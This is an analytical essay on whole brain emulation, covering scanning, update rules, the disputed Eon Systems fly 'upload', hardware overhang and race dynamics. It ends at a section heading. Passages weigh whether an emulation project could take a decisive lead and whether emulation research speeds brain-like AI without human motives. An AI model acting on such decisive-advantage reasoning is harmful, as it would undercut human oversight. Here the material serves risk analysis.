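# The risks of whole brain emulation, and their bearing on plans for digital minds and advanced AI

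## What is whole brain emulation, and how close is it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as a computer program. Scientists would scan the brain in fine detail, work out how its cells act on one another, and write software that reproduces their activity closely enough to behave as the brain's owner would. The running program is called an emulation, though some writers say "upload" or "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. The modern discussion goes back to a technical roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published in 2008, when the subject was almost entirely theoretical.

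Neuroscientists would like to use whole brain emulation to inspect a brain while it remembers and decides. Clinicians would like to try treatments on software before trying them on patients. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a machine mind built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. But a mind that runs on a computer would also be a file that people could copy, edit or delete, and most of the catastrophes that writers have imagined for this technology start there. How seriously to take them depends first on what an emulation is and how close anyone has come to making one.

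### Emulation, simulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever internal means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the original's chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates the difference with weather forecasts and video games. A weather model predicts next week's temperature fairly well but then drifts away from the real weather, because its approximations are coarser than the atmosphere. A program that reproduces the logic of an old games console, including its processor and memory, will run the console's games correctly even in situations that nobody has tried.

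A language model trained on someone's diary counts as a simulation. It can learn the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If someone asks about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model will probably invent a plausible answer. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

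Neuroscientists also build "digital twins", models fitted to brain scans of a living person, which are easier to mistake for emulations because they contain simulated neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at 1/120 of natural speed, and covered about five minutes of biological time. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, but MRI is far too coarse to show single cells or the connections between them, so the model's connections were educated guesses. They also gave each neuron only about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. If memories are stored in particular connections, the model cannot contain that researcher's memories, because the scan did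 not capture them.

The definition doesn't say how much detail is enough. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) sets a minimum: roughly all the neurons, an accurate map of their connections, a diversity of cell types, each neuron represented at least as a single point, and a time resolution fine enough for individual nerve impulses. It defines "whole brain" as 95% of the neurons, so an emulation of a human brain could still lack more than four billion. The minimum does not include learning, so a program could meet it and be unable to form a memory. It is a good standard for neuroscience but too low for most arguments about emulated people, which assume someone who can hold a job or change their mind.

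### The three steps

The first step is to scan the brain's structure. After the animal dies, technicians preserve its brain with chemicals, remove it, and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, software traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

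With present methods, scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. Methods that leave the head intact, such as MRI and scalp recordings, cannot resolve single neurons. Microscopes that can resolve synapses, the junctions between neurons, need thin or specially treated tissue. Newer techniques also work only on dead tissue. Expansion microscopy soaks preserved tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses and coloured labels can mark particular proteins. X-ray methods allow thicker slices. With anything like these methods, the first person to be emulated will have died beforehand or will die for the scan. One advantage of dead tissue is that a laboratory can take as long as it likes to scan it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of a mouse brain would fill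 about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and those of a human brain two thousand exabytes or more; their web edition gives about half as much for each.

The second step is to work out how each part behaves and how it changes. A wiring map made by electron microscopy shows which neurons connect, but reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. To learn about these effects, researchers record activity in living brains by inserting electrodes or making neurons glow when active. They also use light to switch chosen neurons on and off while watching how the others respond. Because the scan is fatal, researchers must make all recordings of a given brain beforehand and infer whatever they didn't measure from its structure or from other brains.

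The hardest part of this step concerns the update rules, the processes by which neurons and their connections change over minutes to weeks. Many brain models have none, and the commonest type of model neuron, called "leaky integrate-and-fire", shows what follows. Each neuron *i* has one changing quantity, a voltage V, which in outline obeys

τ · dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + Σ_j w_ij · (impulses arriving from neuron *j*)

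Arriving impulses push the voltage up or down, and the first term on the right lets it leak back towards its resting value over a time of about τ. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The weight w_ij is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and here it is a constant. Even a thousand tastes of sugar would leave the weights unchanged, and the network would return to its original state once the activity died away. Circulating activity can hold a trace of the taste, but only for a short time. A network that learns needs a further equation for how each w_ij changes with the activity of the two neurons it connects and with chemical signals in the surrounding tissue. In one well-known family of such rules, a connection grows stronger when neuron *j* fires just before neuron *i*, and weaker when the order is reversed. Real brains also grow new connections and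 remove old ones. A human emulation with fixed weights would start with the memories present at the scan and add no lasting ones, while wrong update rules could slowly alter the person's character.

The third step is to run the model with a simulated body and surroundings, or in a robot. In an animal, each movement changes what the brain senses, which changes the next movement, and hormones from the rest of the body act on the brain throughout. Running the model this way is also the main test of the work. Researchers compare the model's activity with recordings they didn't use to fit it, and its behaviour with the real animal's. They use the mismatches to decide what to measure next.

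### A mind as a file

At any instant, an emulation would consist of stored numbers, such as voltages and connection strengths, and the program that updates them. This would give whoever controls the computer several abilities that the arguments about risk depend on.

They could copy the program, and the two copies would share every memory up to the moment of copying, then diverge. They could also save its state at one moment and restart it from there as often as they liked, so that a thousand runs would each begin with the same person in the same mood, unaware of the other runs. They could pause the program for a second or a century, and the emulated person wouldn't notice the gap. They could also delete it with a command, which would leave no body.

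Andregg (2026) argues in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that emulations could run faster than real time because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. That compares single components, but a brain's activity is mostly communication between components. The Fudan model ran 120 times slower than real time, and memory and the links between processors currently limit simulations at that scale. Still, an emulation doesn't have to run at biological speed, and faster hardware would make the emulated mind faster.

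Any number in an emulation's file can be changed immediately, but knowing which change would make a person more patient, for example, requires an understanding of the brain that copying it does not. Researchers already routinely make crude edits to small models. They silence single neurons in software versions of the fly brain and compare the results with living flies in which they have silenced the same cells.

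### The position in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in five animals. The table draws on their review, and its descriptions of the mouse and human models come from Asimov Press.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded, cell by cell | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half the neurons | nervous system and body together, a few behaviours |
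| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing still under correction | about 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | single circuits, one of them in a swimming robot |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | complete and corrected in both sexes | upper third of the brain | whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons, 1% | pieces of cortex |
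| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | tiny samples from patients | full neuron count, guessed wiring |

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Recording neural activity lags behind, and in brains the size of a mouse's it may never reach every cell, because light and electrodes can penetrate living tissue only to a limited depth. No one has recorded every impulse of every neuron in a whole brain of any species. The project's three-page summary, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), concludes that the main barrier is experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. That is easy to accept for insects, since a single graphics processor can already run a nervous system of that size. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues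 estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

The worm is the best evidence that a wiring map is not enough. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and four decades later no one has emulated it. The most complete model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, from 2024, covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. One obstacle is that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Another is that worm neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the synapses. As a result, when researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, signals often failed to follow the routes that the anatomy predicts. Purely statistical prediction is also limited by a shortage of data. A group that trained neural networks on recordings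 from 284 worms could forecast activity for up to about 20 seconds, and its results imply that a forecast of about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. They set each weight w_ij to the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, made it positive or negative according to whether neuron *j* excites or inhibits, and multiplied all the weights by one common factor. They fitted only that factor, using the known response of a feeding neuron to sugar. When they activated taste and touch neurons in the model, its predictions agreed with experiments on real flies in 91% of 164 cases. This is impressive for such a crude model, but the result concerns feeding and grooming,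 two circuits that biologists already knew well, and the common factor was fitted to the feeding circuit itself.

People disagree about how well such crude models can work. In the comments under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that artificial neural networks still work after heavy pruning and rounding, that single neurons matter less as brains grow, and that imperfect emulations may therefore work better than expected. Another replied that rounding errors are independent and tend to cancel, whereas a missing signalling pathway pushes the whole brain in one direction, as about a hundred micrograms of LSD does. The first reader answered that such an error already shows up in a small cluster of neurons in a dish, where it is easy to catch. The objection still seems stronger for a human emulation, because a test in a dish can only reveal missing pathways that somebody thought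 to test for, and some effects that matter in a person might take months to appear.

### The Eon fly

The fly model became famous in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards pieces of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. Beside it, a cloud of flickering dots represents its brain. On 8 March Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly" and called it a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". He described no test of the embodied fly that would produce this figure, which is the same as the 2024 model's score without a body. He did say that the fly's neurons have no update rules and that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

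Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains the system. The system connects Shiu's brain model and an existing model of the fly's visual system to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg or dust landing on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain (a real fly has more than a thousand) and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate flies' movements, carry out these instructions for another 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects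 the body. They called the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does, and wrote that the work does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

Critics objected more to the word "uploaded" than to the engineering. Eon's model lacks a nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which coordinates a real fly's legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that because the virtual body can already walk and groom, a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The video therefore cannot show whether the connectome contributes anything. Andregg defended the word by saying that uploading comes in degrees. The essay counters that by this measure any brain model that uses anatomical data is a partial upload, including Shiu's from two years earlier, so the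 word would not indicate how far the field has come.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. Her team connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and got the fly to walk by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust an artificial network between the two. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suspects that any random network might do as well in Eon's system. The comparison between Brunton's experiment and Eon's system is imperfect. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon's own account mentions only hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation, and the company has not published enough to settle the matter. The scientists who reviewed the team's paper,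 *The digital sphinx*, for the journal *eLife* agreed with its warning but criticized its method, because the team had not tried a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's. Worms also crawl by rhythmic undulation, so their wiring may be a better source of walking rhythms than the mismatch between worm and fly suggests.

The brain inside Eon's fly meets most of the minimum requirements for emulation but misses at least one, because it distinguishes its neurons by little more than whether they excite or inhibit. An observer can learn almost nothing more about the brain from the body. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also co-wrote the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns equity in Eon.

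One of the gaps has since begun to close. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system that traces its connections with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. Modellers could in principle use such a map to replace hand-chosen links with real ones, but they would still lack the update rules. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that faithfully emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and considers it possible within the decade. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's.

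## Why might emulations arrive suddenly and be put to use too early?

A project to emulate a human needs a detailed scan, an understanding of neurons and enough computing power. Researchers might finish these in any order, perhaps decades apart. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that how risky the technology is probably depends on that order. Emulation isn't possible until the last of the three is ready, and by then the other two are already in place.

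### Which piece comes last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored the possible orders by simulation. In outline, the model takes

T_emulation = the latest of (T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

and draws each date at random from a range that Sandberg chose. Project budgets run from a million to a billion dollars, for example, and scanning takes about ten years from a serious start. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, because he saw no way to estimate how long such an open-ended problem will take. Over 100,000 runs, computing power came last 56% of the time, neuroscience 35% and scanning 8%. With an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last 51% of the time and computing only 32%. Sandberg warned that the predictions need "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. His descriptions of what each order would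 be like are more useful than the percentages.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation would use about as much hardware as its makers could afford, somewhere between a million and a billion dollars' worth in Sandberg's runs. He treats a million dollars as roughly the price at which an emulation begins to compete with a human worker, so there would be few emulations at first and most would lose money. Some would also need enormous amounts of electricity. Scanners would already have been working for years, so a project could choose among many stored brain scans, even if it could afford to run only one or two. Other people would have plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals and anyone could estimate from the price of chips when a human emulation would become affordable.

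If scanning were the last technology to be ready, there would be many emulations copied from very few people. Computers would be cheap and neuroscientists would already know how to turn a scan into an emulation, so a project could make as many copies of the first scanned brain as it had computers to run them. Thousands of emulations might come from two or three people, and any flaw in one person's scan would recur in every copy. Outsiders would have moderate warning. Sandberg compares scanning to the mapping of the human genome as an engineering project, and outsiders might notice a decade of building microscopes, though they would also have to realize that scanning was the only technology still missing.

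If understanding comes last, a very large number of emulations could be running almost immediately, and hardly anyone would expect them. Sandberg points out that before the breakthrough, the public might have seen no progress for a long time and stopped paying attention. The number of different people among the emulations would depend on how many brains laboratories had scanned and stored by then.

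Recent reviews, including Zanichelli and colleagues' summary, emphasize computing less than Sandberg's main result does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo that relies mainly on their report, divides the remaining work into scanning and "functionalization" (turning the scan into a model that runs), and treats these as largely independent problems. But the forecasters surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) listed computing power as a constraint alongside scanning. The Fudan simulation partly supports them. Running even that crude model of a human brain in real time would take about 1.7 million graphics processors if the work divided perfectly among them, which it would not. The scanning, functionalization and computing power needed to emulate a human brain are all still missing.

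For the fruit fly, however, computing power is cheap and the wiring is mapped. The main gap is understanding, particularly of the update rules. If someone worked out those rules tomorrow, they could run a learning fly on every graphics processor they could rent. All of these flies would be copies of the few animals whose brains laboratories have already sliced and traced.

### Hardware overhang and the case for arriving early

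Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that it would be safer for emulation to happen sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Their reasoning comes from an earlier argument about AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the claim that cheap hardware will bring human-level AI within a few decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk on the subject, Sandberg explains that if software turns out to be the harder part, hardware would keep improving past the level that human-level AI requires. When the software worked, there would be a hardware overhang, a stock of computers already large enough to run very many copies or very fast ones. Sandberg adds that the same thing could happen with brain emulation if the neuroscience held it up.

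The arithmetic is simple. If H is the computing capacity that a project can obtain and c is the capacity that one emulation needs, the first population is

N = H / c

Suppose, for illustration, that N would be 1,000 if the last step were finished on schedule, and that the available hardware doubles every two years. A ten-year delay would allow five doublings and raise the first population to 2⁵ × 1,000 = 32,000. A twenty-year delay would raise it to about a million. If the brain also turned out to need only a tenth of the detail assumed, c would fall tenfold and N would rise by another factor of ten. After the ten-year delay, the project could instead run the original 1,000 emulations 32 times faster, provided that a brain's work can be divided among that many processors.

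Sandberg's simulation contains much larger overhangs than these. He counted how many emulations a million dollars would run on the day the first one worked. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical runs gave fewer than a thousand, but a substantial minority gave billions. The most extreme results came from runs in which the brain was unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came late, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. A post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, *Computing cost floor soon*, criticizes the model's assumption that the price of computing will soon reach a floor and stay there. If the criticism is right, scanning or neuroscience would come last more often than Sandberg estimated, and late breakthroughs would create even larger overhangs.

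The simulation doesn't show that an early emulation would arrive gently. Runs in which scanning or neuroscience came last tended to finish earlier than those in which computing did, partly because of the dates Sandberg assumed. The case for "sooner is safer" rests on a comparison. If the missing piece is an insight about neurons, getting it in 2040 would release about a thousandth as many emulations as getting it in 2060, at the same rate of doubling. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) comes to a similar conclusion and recommends doing the research as soon as possible, while limited computing power still acts as a natural barrier. But an early arrival also leaves less time to prepare, and Sandberg thinks that adapting to emulation may take decades of worldwide effort. Arriving early is safer only if the benefit of a smaller first population outweighs the loss of preparation time.

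Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer for laboratories to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. The advantage is presumably that there would be more people to copy, so no single person or small group would supply all the first emulations. They don't mean that more copies would be safer in themselves, since their main argument favours a gradual start.

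They call this prediction "weaker and more scenario-dependent", and there are good reasons for caution. Scanning before understanding is also the order of events that produces the surprise breakthrough and the overhang, so any gain in variety may come with less warning. The stored scans might also be useless. A laboratory that doesn't yet know which receptors matter can't be sure of labelling them, and if the method also requires recordings from the living brain, no one can make them afterwards. At the $100 per neuron that recent zebrafish work cost, mapping one human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and it would still cost $8.6 billion after a thousandfold fall in price. Nobody would build a large library of scans at that price. The fly's wiring has been mapped before its neurons are understood, which is supposedly the safer order, yet only a few individual flies have been mapped.

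### Could the first project gain a decisive lead?

A sudden arrival would matter most if the first project to succeed could gain a lead that nobody could close. Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of technology, argued about this in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

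Hanson's essay "Emulations Go Foom" describes a huge but ordinary commercial race. Once a billion dollars buys a 1% chance of success, dozens of groups will try, and most will fail within a decade. Eventually one will make an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, but it will probably cost more to run than a human worker earns. News of the success will attract heavy investment in its rivals. Hanson can't think of many fundamentally different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the others to copy the method quickly and doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader will then work on making the emulation cheaper, mostly through thousands of small improvements that leak to competitors. Selling emulations will take more months or years, while regulators approve them and customers work out how to use them. The winners might become extremely rich, and a leading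 country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson doesn't see how one project could take over.

Shulman replied in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that the race changes once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire. The leading project can then staff itself with copies of its own best people, who already know the design. He describes the process with three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on improving emulation software; h, the hardware the project has; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises. Then

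ds/dt = h · e(s)

Nobody knows the shape of e(s), and growth will slow if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough. But whatever the shape, if h stays constant over time, starting with 32 times as much hardware makes every stage happen 32 times sooner. Improvements that would have taken ten years would take less than four months. Shulman thinks a project could get that hardware from its government, which would probably nationalize the project, or by secretly selling music, games and other work that its emulations produced.

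The equation assumes that researcher-years add up, so that a million researchers achieve in a day what one would achieve in a million days. Sandberg argues in his post that this is wrong for AI research. He thinks 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because new ideas depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Emulations could avoid part of this problem by running faster, since a researcher running at a hundred times normal speed would have a century of consecutive thought in a year. But they would still have to wait for any experiment on living tissue, so Shulman's argument is strongest for improvements to software, where the experiments also run on computers.

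Hanson objected that making money from emulations doesn't give a firm any special ability to make cheaper ones, because anyone with money can pay for research. James Miller, another participant in the debate, added that a rival could borrow all the money it needed if investors expected it to become profitable. Shulman answered that the leader would get far more research out of each dollar, since only it could hire cheap emulated engineers. That advantage would shrink if the leader rented those engineers to outsiders, because its rivals could then hire them too. Hanson thought the leader would find the revenue too tempting to refuse, while Shulman thought that it would earn more by waiting and that no government would let it sell anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's other author, pointed out that many software companies sell services without releasing their code.

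Neither man had evidence beyond historical comparisons, which point in different directions. Industrial techniques have usually spread fast, as Hanson said, but militaries have sometimes kept project secrets for years. The order in which the technologies arrive helps clarify their disagreement. In Hanson's story, rivals catch up in the interval between the first emulation and the first cheap one. That interval would probably exist if computing power came last. With a large hardware overhang, however, the first emulation could already be cheaper than a human worker, and the leader could begin copying its engineers before anyone else knew it had succeeded.

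The interval might be short even without an overhang. Hanson expects the first emulation to include far more biological detail than it needs, so that engineers soon find ways to reduce the computing power it requires by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold reduction would have the same effect on the population as about thirteen years of hardware doubling every two years. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such large reductions without understanding the brain well enough to improve it as well. If he is right, a project that had copied a brain without understanding it would make them slowly. If Hanson is right, an emulation held back only by computing power could become common within a few years, which is less gradual than Eckersley and Sandberg's argument suggests.

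### The pressure to hurry

People may take risks in pursuit of a decisive lead even if no such lead is possible. Hanson estimated that exclusive rights to an emulation cheaper than most human workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. He also observed that few investors will tolerate ten years of losses, so a project that promised to spend the tenth year checking its results would struggle to raise money. He pictured engineers reducing costs by trying "multitudes of ways to cut corners" and seeing whether the emulation stays sane. This test would catch a mind that had stopped working, but it could easily miss a slow change in memory or character.

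Governments might feel more pressure than firms. In his essay "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller imagines a first emulation that runs on rented hardware worth billions and takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. It would be economically useless, but everyone would expect its successors to be cheap, and he suspects that governments would respond by spending trillions of dollars on crash programmes. He describes the American and Chinese militaries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win, and that people who expect total war tend to bring it about. Still, the pressure Miller describes requires only that each government suspects the other of racing.

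A careful project would be slow, and more money could only partly speed it up. Researchers would want to emulate several kinds of animal, let the emulations learn, and compare them with real animals for months, because errors in the update rules may take that long to appear. Running the emulations faster wouldn't shorten the comparison much, since the living animals would still age at the usual rate. The scanned animal would be dead, so researchers would have to compare its emulation mainly with other members of the species. Testing a human emulation would be harder, because no other person has the same memories, and only people who knew the original could judge whether the emulation still behaved like that person a year later.

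Scanning destroys the brain, which adds to the difficulty. When a model of a fly fails, researchers can collect better data from another fly. A person can be scanned only once, so if the scan missed something important, better data would have to come from somebody else. Engineers could correct faulty software and rebuild the emulation from the same images, but they could never recover a detail that the microscope missed or a recording that nobody made. If such data were missing, the project would have to choose between abandoning someone who had died for the scan and running a version it knew to be incomplete. With investors, relatives and perhaps a government waiting for the result, it could easily be tempted to run that version anyway.

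Choosing suitable volunteers wouldn't solve this. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends that the first candidate be of an appropriate age and have no brain injury or mental disorder. Such a person would usually have many years left to live, and so would lose the most if the scan failed. Dying patients would lose less, but their brains might make poorer templates.

### Would the animals come first?

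A common reply is that nobody will go straight to emulating a human. Researchers are starting with smaller animals, and the world would surely notice an emulated mouse that remembered its maze and behaved like the original. How much warning this would give depends again on which prerequisite for emulation is met last.

Emulations would arrive most gradually if computing power were the last required technology to mature. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. If the cost of an emulation rose in proportion to the number of neurons, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, a mouse emulation would follow the fly by about 18 years and a human emulation would follow the mouse by about 20. These figures are illustrative, and a rich enough project could shorten the gaps by spending more. If a laboratory could emulate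 a mouse for a million dollars, a government could emulate a human that same year for about 1.2 billion. But it would have only one emulation, and it would still take about 20 years for the cost of a human emulation to fall to a million dollars.

If scanning is the last technology needed for emulation, money could speed up the final step more than if emulation were waiting on faster chips that don't exist yet. The images of a human brain would take up about two thousand times as much storage as those of a mouse brain, but an organization could buy more microscopes and run them in parallel. The warning would last about as long as it took to build and run the machines. Automation could also shorten it. Asimov Press describes PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that uses AI to proofread traced neurons at about 67,200 cubic microns per hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would still take some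 15,000 hours, but more computers can speed up proofreading.

The animal sequence gives the least reliable warning if understanding of the brain comes after scanning and computing power. Suppose that laboratories have scanned mice and a few people, computers are plentiful, and every emulation fails because neuroscientists have the wrong rules for how connections between neurons change. Mammal brains have much in common, so a discovery that fixed the mouse emulation might fix the human one within months. But the human brain could also depend on cell types or chemical signals that the mouse lacks, which would leave more time to prepare. Nobody can tell in advance which would happen.

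Progress so far hasn't followed the order of size either. Biologists mapped the worm's wiring in 1986 and there is still no complete emulation of it, yet the fly's wiring has produced the more successful model of a whole brain. A complete worm emulation therefore can't be relied on as an early warning for larger animals. A public announcement may not settle whether an emulation has succeeded, as the dispute over Eon's fly showed, and after a few more like it, people might not believe a genuine claim about a mouse. Many respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* expect human emulation to arrive only in the distant future or after AGI, if it ever does, and the survey also notes that AI could speed it up. If AI solved the remaining problems in neuroscience in quick succession, mouse and human emulations could arrive very close together, when computers were already abundant.

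Warning also helps little if nobody acts on it. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg considered setting up institutions in advance to limit an arms race after a late breakthrough, and even slowing hardware improvement. He thought both would be very hard, because few people will pay year after year to guard against something that hasn't happened.

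## Could research towards emulation speed up more dangerous AI?

A rushed or badly timed launch can only go wrong once somebody has a working emulation. Research towards emulation might do harm even if nobody ever finishes one. To emulate a brain, researchers would have to work out how it learns, and a company that wanted a clever machine rather than a copy of a person could take that discovery and ignore the rest. The argument has five steps:

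1. Research towards emulation produces partial results long before it produces an emulated person.
2. Some of those results reveal how the brain learns.
3. AI developers can use them.
4. The AI they build this way will lack human motives.
5. Unfinished research therefore does harm, even if a finished emulation would have helped.

A partial brain emulation is software that reproduces some of the brain's working parts or learning methods without reproducing a person. AI that borrows designs from the brain in this way is called neuromorphic AI.

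### From a conference worry to a case against the field

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman asked whether anyone could make emulation arrive before other forms of advanced AI. Salamon, who gave the talk, considered computing, scanning and neuroscience, the same three inputs as in Sandberg's model. She thought progress in computing would be hard to influence and scanning could be automated. Neuroscience seemed to her the most likely bottleneck, so extra funding could help there. But progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, and she left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

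The inputs probably don't help emulation and neuromorphic AI equally. A detailed scan of one person's brain is essential for emulating that person, but of little use to someone who only wants a learning method. An emulation that learns and a neuromorphic AI both need something like the brain's update rules. These rules are the likeliest bottleneck for emulation and the input that neuromorphic AI needs most, so money spent on them for emulation also supports neuromorphic AI. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered whether a push for emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI instead.

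The fullest recent version of this argument is an essay on the forum LessWrong, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Its author is probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, since a commenter addresses the author as a co-author of a paper on logical induction and one of the author's replies links to Benson-Tilsen's notes. The essay mentions $500 million in funding that the press reported on 4 June 2026, so it was probably written that summer.

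The author thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful despite its large risks, but objects to the research needed to get there. Solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad", because it is much easier to get some of the brain's abilities into a computer than all of them. On this view, the research does net harm until it fully succeeds, and most projects that make real progress will stop short of that.

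A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. Let H be the harm from partial results, which a project causes whether or not it goes on to succeed. Let B be the benefit of a finished emulation, and p the chance that a project which gets far enough to cause the harm also finishes in time to bring the benefit. The research is worthwhile only if

p × B > H

If the benefit were ten times the harm, a project would need more than a one-in-ten chance of finishing to be worthwhile. The author expects this chance to be low, because a human emulation needs many parts of the brain to work at once and some of them will be very hard to reach. The essay's percentages are illustrations, though, and a project that has solved less than 5% of the problems may do no harm.

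### Do useful parts come before a whole person?

Research towards emulation would produce partial results first unless it yielded almost nothing until it yielded everything. The essay describes an imagined scanning method that produces no data for the first 95% of its development and then a complete scan. The author finds this implausible, and the field's progress so far supports that judgement, since researchers already have models of single circuits, wiring maps without update rules, and recordings from parts of brains.

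Even the cautious plan of emulating animals first would produce partial results. When a reader defended that plan, the essay's author replied that somebody else could enlarge the mouse emulation's cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) many times over and train it. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would become intelligent. If it did, AI developers could use each new animal emulation as a component, even though it would also give the public some warning.

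Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, also expects brain-like AI to come before emulation. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, gives several reasons why emulation might take years longer even if a complete human wiring map already existed:

- Developers of brain-like AI could replace any part of the brain they didn't understand with an artificial component. An emulation of a particular person would need the original part.
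- The best way to run the brain's methods on a chip might differ greatly from the way neurons run them. A new AI could learn from scratch in the new format, but a person's existing memories might not survive translation.
- An emulation might need data that a wiring map doesn't contain, such as the state of genes inside each neuron.
- An adult's brain has learned to control a particular body, and might adapt badly to a different one.

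The order of events seems likely, but that doesn't tell us how dangerous the early results would be. The essay defines partial brain emulation broadly enough to include an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron, even if it can't think or learn, as well as the tools for making one. In the comments, Byrnes objected that the argument was too generic, and that what matters is what each result makes possible. The author replied that the breadth was deliberate, because we can know that a project that produced a true human emulation must have produced dangerous abilities some time before, even if we don't know which kind of research is dangerous.

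That argument is convincing for a project that succeeds, but less useful for judging one that may stop early. Shiu's fly model has fixed connection strengths, so an AI developer could learn very little from it about how a fly learns. Large parts of emulation research could continue for years without coming close to discovering the rules by which a brain updates its connection strengths, so the essay's case against those parts is weaker.

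### Wiring maps and learning rules

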